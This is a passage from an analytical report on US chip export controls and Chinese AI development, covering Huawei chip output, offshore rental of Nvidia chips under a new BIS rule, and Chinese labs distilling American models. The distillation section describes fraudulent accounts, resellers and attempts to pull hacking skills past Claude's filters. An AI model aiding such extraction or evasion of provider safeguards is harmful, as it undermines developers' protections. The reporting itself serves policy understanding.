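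Cunningham finds Liang's ratio of four Ascends to one GB300 reasonable for serving users but too favorable to Huawei for pre-training. At eight or ten to one, 16,000 Ascends would equal 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s. Cunningham also estimates that the allocation could process 3 to 5 trillion tokens a day with V4-Pro, or 11 to 17 trillion with mostly the smaller V4-Flash. Paying customers needed roughly 3 to 10 trillion a day. Huawei's chips could therefore probably have served most of DeepSeek's customers, but this does not show that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on them.

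In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Ascend 950s were already handling substantial live traffic for V4.1-Flash, according to TechNode. DeepSeek is well placed to know what its servers run on, but "substantial" could mean a tenth of the traffic or most of it, and the claim is about serving the model rather than training it.

The best evidence for pre-training on Chinese chips comes from Meituan, a food delivery company. It says it trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 domestic chips. The model uses only about 48 billion parameters for each token and learned from 35 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule the training took

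6 × (4.8 × 10¹⁰) × (3.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

Meituan did not name the chip, but said it had less memory than an 80 GB Nvidia H800. That rules out the 910C and the 950 and suggests the older Ascend 910B, which has 64 GB and does at most 376 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If the chips ran at 30% of that speed and lost 40% of their time to failures and delays, 50,000 of them would need about 34 days:

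1.0 × 10²⁵ ÷ (3.76 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 × 0.6 × 50,000 × 86,400) ≈ 34

The claim is therefore plausible, but nobody outside Meituan has verified it. Meituan has not disclosed how long the run took or how often chips failed. LongCat-2.0 performs well below the leading models, at around the level of Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. If the chips were 910Bs, many probably contained logic made by TSMC and memory made by Samsung, so "domestic" may mean only that a Chinese company designed them.

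A Chinese developer could probably train a much better model on chips made in China. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips could pre-train a model on the scale of Kimi K3 in about 49 days, compared with five days for the same number of GB300s. That is about a sixth of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The developer would need the chips for much longer than 49 days, since the final training run may use a fifth or less of the compute that goes into developing a model.

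### Did the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

China wanted its own AI chips well before the 2022 export controls. In its 2017 AI plan, the government named hardware as a weak point, and Huawei released its first Ascend 910 in 2019.

China's effort to make its own chips grew much larger after the U.S. export rules of October 2022. Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer, according to Patel and colleagues. A state fund that started in 2024 put $2 billion into CXMT. The rules are unlikely to explain all of this growth, because Washington had already put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019.

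The limits on Nvidia's sales clearly helped Huawei find customers, as Nvidia lost much of a market it had dominated. But Huawei still can't make enough chips to meet demand, so its prices keep rising. The shortage makes it hard to believe a Huawei executive's claim in 2025, reported in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American curbs.

The limits on equipment and memory explain much of that shortage. Patel and colleagues estimate that with enough HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. The estimate shows how much logic capacity goes unused for lack of memory, but it is too high as a guess at what Huawei would have made without controls, since many of the buyers would then have chosen Nvidia. In trade talks in 2025, Chinese officials also treated memory as a priority, asking Washington to relax the limits on HBM but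 not those on lithography machines or on orders from TSMC.

Gaps have weakened the controls on chipmaking equipment. Japan and the Netherlands often matched new American rules six months late or not at all, which gave Chinese factories time to stock up. ASML could still sell China an older type of machine that can make 7-nanometer chips. CXMT bought years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected to be put on the Entity List, but it was still not on the list in September 2025. Advance warning of controls led China to buy foreign tools sooner, but it did not speed up China's development of its own.

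Huawei has moved up the release of its next chips. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027* (2026) reports that the Ascend 960DT is due in the first quarter of 2027, with 288 GB of memory more than twice as fast as the 950DT's. But Huawei has told some customers that the chip will mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves, according to The Information. Eight of the largest HBM3E units would supply 288 GB and, at $4,000 each, would cost $32,000, excluding the processor.

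Epoch AI expects that, with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would make the equivalent of about 1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That would be enough to train many models, but still less than Nvidia is likely to make in 2026.

The export controls have also led Huawei's engineers to work on stacking one layer of logic on another, which fits more transistors into the same area without EUV machines. The company calls this technique LogicFolding. The controls don't cover most of the tools for bonding the layers. Huawei has begun with small phone processors, where two layers that each work 70% of the time give a good pair about half the time. At the same defect rate, 800 mm² dies would yield fewer than 2 good pairs in 100. Huawei plans its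 first stacked Ascend for 2030, while Nvidia is expected to stack much denser logic in 2028.

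## Renting chips in data centers abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer that could not legally import Nvidia's best chips could usually rent them in another country. Chinese companies probably rent between 670,000 and 1 million H100e this way, roughly the computing power of all the chips Huawei will make in 2026. Since November 19, a BIS rule has required a license to supply chips for large rental arrangements. The rule's effect depends on how many licenses BIS grants and whether BIS can find out who the customers are.

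### Why renting was legal

The export rules controlled where a chip went and who received it, but not who used it over a network. A remote customer sends in data and gets back results, such as the weights of a trained model, while the chip stays where it is. The law firm Wiley (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, traces this limit to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that its rules did not cover computing power supplied through the cloud. BIS repeated that position in 2014.

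Chinese companies needed a license to buy advanced chips anywhere in the world. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026 that the requirement included their foreign subsidiaries. But a Malaysian company could buy the same chips without a license and rent them to a Chinese company.

BIS could have stopped this earlier by attaching conditions to chip exports. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, suggests why neither the Biden nor the Trump administration did. Renting earned money for American companies, and allowing it meant Washington could still threaten to restrict it later. It may also have helped American intelligence agencies, which can legally collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad, though Tan is unsure how valuable that information is.

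Congress has tried to change the law. The House passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House has since passed a revised version, which was still pending in July 2026, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

### How much Chinese companies rent

Cloud providers don't publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers, and King (2026) knows of none that report it to the US government. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King therefore estimates an upper and a lower bound.

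For the upper bound, King starts with the 20 million H100e that the leading chip designers sold from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips leaves about 16 million. Subtracting the roughly 5 million that America's leading AI developers use leaves 11 million, and sorting through the remaining buyers lowers the figure to about 9 million. Chinese companies could reach that figure only by renting every chip on the market, which is unrealistic.

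The lower bound, 670,000 H100e, comes from reports of what Chinese companies actually rent. King thinks the true number is probably close to this if the reports are accurate. ChinaTalk estimates about 1 million. The two estimates probably rely on some of the same news reports, so their rough agreement only modestly supports either one.

King calculates that 670,000 H100e would increase China's compute by over 60%. That implies a baseline of about 1.1 million, which seems to leave out smuggled chips. The increase is about a third if measured against the roughly 2 million H100e inside China. But rented chips are often better than those in China, where the H20 makes up much of the legal supply. According to Tan, Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

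Reporters have described several of the arrangements:

- Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200s, a chip from the Blackwell generation.
- INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center to train AI for finance and science.
- ByteDance reached B200s through a Malaysian cloud provider, as Zuhair reports in *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance*.
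- Alibaba used Nvidia chips that a company called Speedmatrix ran for it at a YTL data center in Johor, in southern Malaysia. The Business Times attributes this to The New York Times. Speedmatrix is a subsidiary of Megaspeed, the Singaporean company at the center of the smuggling allegations, according to Tom's Hardware.

Tencent's 15,000 chips amount to roughly 34,000 H100e, so reaching King's lower bound would take about 20 deals of that size. The INF Tech deal is much smaller, at 2,300 Blackwell chips. Tan considers that enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. This is true of the largest American models, but the chips equal about 5,800 H100s, which could complete in about a month the training run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations worked out earlier.

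Malaysia has gained the most attention as a host. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the country attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly $30 billion) of investment in data centers and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. American cloud companies are also building there, so not all of that is for Chinese customers. But the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that Chinese firms dominate Southeast Asia's rental market. Many of them have reserved capacity for five to seven years.

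### What the November rule requires

BIS released the rule on November 16, a few days after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia. The rule is 132 pages long, and BIS issued it without first asking for comments, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Companies can comment until January 19, 2027. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), includes the unusual statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

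The main provision of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts supplying chips rather than renting them out. A company needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere abroad if it has "knowledge" that the data center will provide a significant volume of computing, defined as more than 12 million TPP, to Chinese companies. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau. The rule also covers companies from the other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Iran and Russia.

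BIS tried to anticipate some ways around this:

- **Several sites:** The limit applies to the combined computing of "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and workloads over a network as a single system.
- **New customers:** A data center that bought its chips for other customers needs a license before it goes over the limit with Chinese ones.
- **Foreign-made servers:** A foreign product with only a little American content often escapes US export rules, but a server with covered American chips in it does not escape this one.

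Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. ByteDance and Alibaba earn much of their money from such systems, so the exemption gives them a lawful reason to rent large numbers of chips. An outsider can't easily tell whether those chips are ranking videos or training a language model.

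A separate provision requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are. BIS chose these five countries because it sees a high risk of diversion there, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. So an American cloud company can bring chips into Johor without a license, but a Malaysian competitor there needs one. The exemption does not cover the main provision, so the American company still needs a license for chips it plans to rent to Chinese customers above the limit.

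BIS will review applications for data centers with Chinese customers case by case, rather than ban the rentals. It has approved direct sales of more than 879,000 H200-class chips to Chinese companies, so it could also approve many rentals.

The rule leaves out data centers inside the United States, because a domestic sale between American companies is not an export. Before the rule came out, Tan warned that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese companies to rent from American ones. The Remote Access Security Act would cover both by treating remote access as an export. However, Chinese companies may be reluctant to use data centers in the US, because American agencies can more easily watch them there.

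### How low the threshold is

A limit in TPP allows fewer chips as chips get faster. One H100 counts as about 15,800 TPP, so the new limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

For Nvidia's newer B300, the answer depends on the number format. Nvidia rates the chip at up to about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 15,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers. BIS uses whichever format gives the higher TPP:

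| Chip and format | TPP per chip | Chips at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 8-bit | 15,800 | 760 |
| B300, 8-bit | 40,000 | 300 |
| B300, 4-bit (the one that counts) | 60,000 | 200 |

Two hundred B300s fill about three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. The largest AI clusters now have more than 100,000 chips and are outgrowing single data centers, as Shilov (2026) explains in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*. A cluster of 100,000 B300s would be 500 times the limit.

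The limit is also low compared with earlier rules. The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule would have exempted shipments of up to 26.9 million TPP a year to each buyer, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That exemption counted only a year's purchases, while the new limit counts all the computing a data center provides to Chinese companies. Garcia Herrero says the new limit covers almost any AI data center. Tan had recommended close scrutiny only of clusters large enough to train frontier models.

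There are two reasonable arguments for a lower limit. The first is that BIS wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, and running them takes fewer chips. If Kimi K3 needs at least 35 H100s, as calculated earlier, 760 H100s could hold about 20 copies, each serving many users. The second is that a low limit makes it harder to split a training run across data centers. A developer would need more than 130 data centers just under the limit to assemble the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, and connecting them well enough to train one model would probably make them "linked". But 760 H100s could still finish the 1.2 × 10²⁵-operation training run in seven or eight months.

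Splitting up the work is much easier when a company only wants to serve users. Copies of a model don't need to communicate with one another, so the company could rent a few hundred chips from each of many unrelated providers. The rule will therefore probably hinder large training runs more than it hinders serving.

### Chips made for front companies

The rule also tightens controls on factories that make chips to other companies' designs. BIS already presumed that any advanced logic chip was a restricted data center chip unless the manufacturer could show otherwise or BIS trusted the designer. The manufacturer could, for example, have a BIS-approved packaging company vouch for the chip. The new rule removes some of these options, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based, according to Morrison Foerster.

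The aim is to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through a front company in a third country. Huawei's alleged orders from TSMC through Sophgo showed how much a hidden buyer can obtain. Honest manufacturers also bear some of the burden. ETNews' *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (2026) reports worries in South Korea that Samsung's factories and local packaging companies will lose a fast way to handle foreign orders.

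### Can BIS enforce it?

Most of the checking falls to exporters and data centers, because BIS is small. Tan cites reviews by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, showing that enforcing controls on physical chips already strains BIS's resources. Rentals are harder to police, because a satellite or a customs officer can't see who is using a server. A Chinese company can rent through a shell company, hide its location with a virtual private network and divide its work among providers.

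The rule's knowledge requirement is also hard to apply. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't avoid the rule by refusing to ask questions. BIS also requires "robust due diligence" on customers and their owners. But a seller that asks and is told a convincing lie may not have the required knowledge. The reported arrangement in Johor would be a hard case, because Speedmatrix operated the chips and Alibaba used them.

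Supporters of controls on renting reply that cloud companies already have much of the information needed to enforce them. Heim and Egan note in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that providers measure each customer's use to bill for it and can also limit it. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, favors requiring providers to verify their customers and report them to the government, much as banks do. The Trump and Biden administrations have both proposed versions of this requirement.

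Billing records show how much a customer uses but not who really owns the customer. They would help most with the biggest customers, because a shell company with no history that rents 15,000 chips is easy to notice and needs more than a billion dollars in funding. Smaller customers will be much harder to find. BIS can cut off the supply of new chips to careless data centers, which is a strong threat. It also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing.

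### Were the earlier rentals lawful?

BIS also makes claims about the legal status of data centers that served Chinese companies before the rule. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". If BIS thinks some of those arrangements were always illegal, their operators could be penalized for past conduct, and applying for a license by February might draw attention to it.

The operators have a good defense in the 2009 and 2014 opinions that providing computing over a network was not subject to the export rules. BIS can reply that it already required a license for chips "for" Chinese companies and that the new rule is "a logical extension" of that requirement. Much may depend on the facts of each deal. A cloud company that bought chips for general use and later found a Chinese customer has a stronger case than one that bought them at a Chinese company's request and reserved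 them all for it.

American officials have disagreed about whether foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies could for a time buy Blackwell chips without licenses. Tech Times describes a possible gap of 18 months in which they may have done so, but Trump administration officials disputed that the gap ever existed. The confusion had some basis, because BIS shelved the AI Diffusion Rule without making clear what would happen to the parts that restated older guidance.

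### The first effects in Asia

Within a week of the rule taking effect, data centers in Asia were looking for new customers. Ronit Jain, whose company Liquid Compute is building an exchange for AI computing, said that providers with Chinese customers had excess capacity and were trying to sell it in the US. His figures, reported in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026), show the price of renting a B300 falling 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24. Jain did not name the sellers.

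The 7% fall in price was small for a market that was supposedly losing some of its biggest customers. The price was still 58% higher than a year earlier, and new B300 orders took 26 to 40 weeks to arrive. If American and European customers quickly take over the spare chips, the data centers will lose little and Chinese developers will have trouble getting the capacity back. But most Chinese customers may not have left yet, since existing services can continue until February.

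Renting was attractive because servers cost so much inside China. In November, a B300 server cost up to $3.4 million on Shenzhen's gray market. Renting eight B300s, the number normally in such a server, costs about $504,000 a year at $7.19 an hour each. For $3.4 million, a company could rent them for nearly seven years, usually with electricity and repairs included. Some companies that lose their rented chips may still turn to smugglers despite the price.

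Malaysia's government told 117 approved data center projects to follow the rule, Stan reports. It also advised operators not to host or serve seven companies on American blacklists, including Megaspeed, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). Investors and lenders are reassessing projects in Johor, Mustaffa writes, and Garcia Herrero expects financiers to be among the losers. Many of these sites were built with borrowed money on the expectation that Chinese customers would pay for years.

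Critics usually warn that such rules will push other countries toward Chinese technology. Tan points out that data centers could come to prefer Chinese chips if American ones require too much paperwork, but also that Chinese suppliers have few chips to export. Huawei can't meet demand at home, so Malaysia can't switch to its chips on a large scale now. It might do so in a few years, so the loss of American influence could come well after any benefit from slowing Chinese developers.

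More restrictions may follow before the region has adjusted to these. Wen (2026) reports in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* that members of Congress want to add several export control measures to the annual defense bill.

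## Training on the outputs of American models

Chinese developers can also benefit from American chips indirectly, by training their models on the answers of American models. Three US security agencies call this practice, known as distillation, the core of the Chinese companies' AI strategy, while people familiar with the companies call it one factor among several. There is fairly good public evidence that distillation happens on a large scale, but much less on how much it helps.

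### How distillation works

A developer sends prompts to a stronger model (the *teacher*) and keeps the good answers. It then trains its own model (the *student*) to predict those answers one token at a time, as it would with any other text. If the answers show how the teacher worked through each problem, the student learns that approach too.

The amount of output used for training can be small. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

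Distillation probably saves the most compute on hard problems. Without a teacher, a developer can have its own model attempt a problem many times and train on the attempts that succeed. A model that succeeds 2% of the time needs 50 attempts on average for each correct solution, while a teacher that succeeds half the time needs two. A teacher can also grade the student's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used Claude this way.

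A model trained on another model's answers picks up its style, patterns of reasoning and use of software tools fairly well, because the answers display them. It picks up little of the knowledge that the prompts don't touch. An outside customer also usually sees only the text of the answers, whereas a developer distilling its own model can also train on the probabilities the model assigned to other possible words. The new model often lacks the original's safeguards, because whoever trains it picks the examples and has little reason to include refusals.

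### The accusations

OpenAI began complaining privately about DeepSeek soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. In a February 2026 memo to the House Select Committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models and of using new methods to evade its defenses, according to the Taipei Times (2026). The same month, Google described an attack that involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, Lawfare reports.

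Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In February, it said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave new counts:

| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
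| Alibaba | None | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.AI | None | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | |

The September counts cover periods of different lengths, so they don't show which company did the most overall. They also seem to include more than training data. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, passed off its answers as their own models' work, and saved at least some of those answers for training. One Moonshot customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, was analyzing surveillance footage and unknowingly sent the data to an American company.

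The White House addressed the issue in an April 2026 memo about "industrial-scale" campaigns. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports Michael Kratsios's argument that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. TechRadar reports that the State Department also sent a cable asking its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments.

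*Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July, about a week after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Kratsios accused the company of building it with outputs from Claude Fable 5. Fable is Anthropic's top line of publicly available models.

The broadest accusation is in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory issued on September 8 by the National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024. They say this saved the companies a lot of time and money. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data.

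### What the accusers have shown

Anthropic has explained how it identified the companies in its February disclosure. It compared internet addresses and other details of the requests, and in some cases other American companies had seen activity from the same accounts. The details of some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The evidence is specific enough to be credible, but outsiders can't check it without the logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

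The three agencies give less evidence. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, they list the American models copied and the skills taken, but don't explain how they know. Parts of the lists look careless. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, and GPT-5 didn't come out until August. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but August is still too late for "mid-2025". Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published for anyone to run.

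The claim that Moonshot used Fable to build Kimi K3 has little public support. The agencies repeat it, but Anthropic, the supposed victim, doesn't mention Fable in its September account of Moonshot. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests over ten days, and that the vast majority went to Opus, another line of models. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence, and that some credited the model's technical innovations.

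Some of the firmest evidence of distillation in general comes from Chinese researchers. According to AsiaOne, an Alibaba team reported in an April 2025 paper that it had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. The paper shows that the company knew the method and found it useful, though this was open research and not a covert campaign.

### The Chinese replies

At talks with US Commerce Department officials in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official. In public, Beijing has called American threats of sanctions and bans "technological bullying", DW reports. The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026) reports that China also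 insists its AI sector has progressed independently. This claim is harder to believe, given what Chinese researchers have published. Chinese government documents encourage distillation, but they don't tell companies to distill American models.

Distillation is standard and isn't illegal in itself. American developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict using their models' answers to train competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

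It is less clear whether breaking those terms also breaks the law. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* calls it a new question whether a model's answers count as trade secrets. It suggests that the law against unauthorized computer access may fit better, because the accounts were fraudulent. Anthropic says that the resellers behind many of these accounts use stolen credit cards and login details. If they do, that is fraud even if distillation itself is legal.

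Another reply is that American developers are hypocrites, since they trained their own models on text scraped from the internet, often without permission. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) also points out that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. The scraping comparison is awkward for the American companies, but the second comparison is weaker because Chinese developers published those models for others to use.

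### How much it contributes

The agencies conclude from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. But scale shows how much effort the companies put in, and is weak evidence of how much they gained. A US official quoted by AsiaOne said Washington believes distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American models. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations disagreed, also citing advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, told DW that much of Kimi K3's success came from talent, infrastructure and resources.

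A rough calculation shows what distillation can't replace. Suppose that Alibaba trained on all 151 million exchanges, and that each supplied 2,000 tokens:

151 million × 2,000 ≈ 300 billion tokens

Meituan's LongCat-2.0 was trained on 35 trillion tokens, more than 100 times as many. A Chinese developer would therefore still have to do almost all of the pre-training itself. Distillation helps mainly in the later stages of training, when a fairly small number of good examples can teach a model to reason or use tools. It can also spare the developer some failed experiments, though outsiders can't tell how many.

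Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, but it gives no figures. Chinese developers also seem to suffer when they lose access, which is stronger evidence that distillation helps them. The Business Times reports that American efforts to block distillation have slowed them, and one of its anonymous sources partly blames those efforts for the delay of Z.AI's GLM-5.5.

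Distillation has probably helped Chinese developers a good deal with reasoning, coding and tool use, the skills the campaigns targeted. Nobody has published enough evidence to estimate how many months it has saved them.

### Kimi K3's uneven scores

Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly at hacking, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced attacks, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain a lot of ordinary programming and few working exploits. A model trained on them could end up with the same imbalance. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their outer safeguards off, which revealed abilities that a distiller could hardly have accessed.

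This is a reasonable guess, but other explanations fit about as well. Other Chinese models also did badly on CAISI's abstract puzzles and long programming tasks, and Anthropic has no obvious reason to block either kind of work, so Kimi K3's weakness at hacking may be part of a general weakness on hard, unfamiliar tasks. Moonshot may also have spent less effort on hacking than on skills its customers pay for. Anthropic's own research also reports that distillation can improve a model's hacking even when the exchanges contain little about hacking, which counts against the guess.

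The argument is harder to make for the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was released three months later and did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on UK AISI's simulated networks. Mythos 5 is not open to the general public, and Anthropic said in September that it had seen no attempts to distill the model. Moonshot probably reached this level without distilling Mythos 5, perhaps through its own training, answers from other American models, or both.

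Anthropic says that Z.AI tried to extract hacking skills from Fable before it released GLM-5.3, but gave up because of the filters. It then turned to another American company's top model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. GLM-5.3 is good at hacking, but the American model's answers may account for only part of that skill, because Z.AI also developed its own practice problems from public data on software flaws.

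### What American companies are doing about it

American developers look for unusual patterns of use, ban the accounts involved and share warnings with one another. Anthropic also makes some suspicious customers prove their identity, and Claude now summarizes its reasoning, which makes its answers less useful for training. The three agencies recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. This could work, but honest customers suspected by mistake would also get worse answers.

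Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that stricter checks make a product harder for everyone to use. Banning accounts achieves little if resellers replace them within hours, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Just Security therefore recommends that the government put the developers on the Entity List and threaten them with sanctions, while Lawfare argues that the White House's April plan is unlikely to deter them. Z.AI's experience with Fable shows that good filters can work, but that a distiller can move to a competitor with weaker ones.

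### What distillation means for chip controls

If Chinese developers can improve their models by training on the answers of American ones, denying China chips blocks only one way for them to gain capability. The American developer pays for the chips that train the original model, and the Chinese developer can reuse each answer as often as it likes. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this is why the method appeals to companies short of compute.

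Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because distilling on a large scale also takes advanced chips. This is true of building a whole model but less so of distillation itself, because training on 300 billion tokens takes less than 1% of the arithmetic needed to train the same model on 35 trillion. Chip controls can limit how good a model a developer can build, but they do little to stop it from collecting American models' answers and training on them.

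Distillation also helps developers catch up more than it helps them take the lead. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. Developers can distill only the models they have access to. If American companies kept their strongest models for their own research, Chinese developers would have to match those models with their own ideas and chips, but the American companies would lose the income from selling access.

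## Whether the restrictions have slowed Chinese developers

The chip restrictions have probably slowed Chinese developers, but nobody can measure by how much, because there is no unrestricted Chinese AI industry to compare with. A lag of four to eight months could come from a shortage of chips, but also from less money, weaker research or a later start. A short lag doesn't show that the restrictions failed, since it might have been even shorter without them.

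### Why simple comparisons fail

Comparing China before and after the restrictions isn't much help, because there is hardly any earlier record to compare with. BIS issued the first chip rules in October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the next month. DeepSeek and Moonshot were founded in 2023.

The rules also had large gaps, and any effect they have had so far came despite those gaps. Until October 2023, Chinese companies could legally buy Nvidia's H800, which does arithmetic as fast as the H100. ChinaTalk counted computing power equivalent to 2.8 million H100s at the end of 2025, more than half of which came from smuggled chips or rentals abroad.

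European developers can buy Nvidia's chips freely, but the leading open-weight models of early 2026 were Chinese. Access to chips is therefore not enough to build a leading model, though we can't tell from this comparison how much better the Chinese models would be with more chips.

### Money, talent and a later start

Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese developers together earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. With so much less income, they would probably buy fewer chips than the American companies even without export restrictions. The internet giants can draw on their other businesses, but that money is running short too. Rhodium Group calculates that the combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and the search company Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Much of their income depends on Chinese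 households, whose spending is slowing.

However, low revenue is partly a result of having few chips, because a developer short of compute builds weaker models and can serve fewer paying customers. Anyone who treats revenue as a separate cause and subtracts its effect will therefore underestimate the effect of the restrictions.

Revenue doesn't set a firm limit on spending either, because investors can cover losses. Anthropic's "optimistic" projection for 2025 was a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to figures from The Information that Epoch AI uses. Chinese start-ups could not raise money on that scale until recently. Z.AI, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised about 9 billion yuan from private investors in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026 they raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion), including from stock market listings, according to Rhodium's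 figures in Phoenix (凤凰网). Investors valued Moonshot at about 50 times its annualized revenue and Anthropic at 21 times. A lack of money therefore probably held these four companies back more in 2025 than it does now.

Talent is harder to judge. McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations rates China at least equal to the US in research talent and algorithms, but his case for the restrictions is stronger if compute is the only American advantage. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, said in January 2026 that Chinese researchers are experts at getting the most out of a few chips but lack "a risk-taking spirit to define the next paradigm". This caution may be partly a result of the chip shortage, because a company with few chips to spare has good reason to avoid risky research.

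The later start should matter less each year. It probably explains more of the gap in 2023 than of the gap today.

### What Chinese developers say about compute

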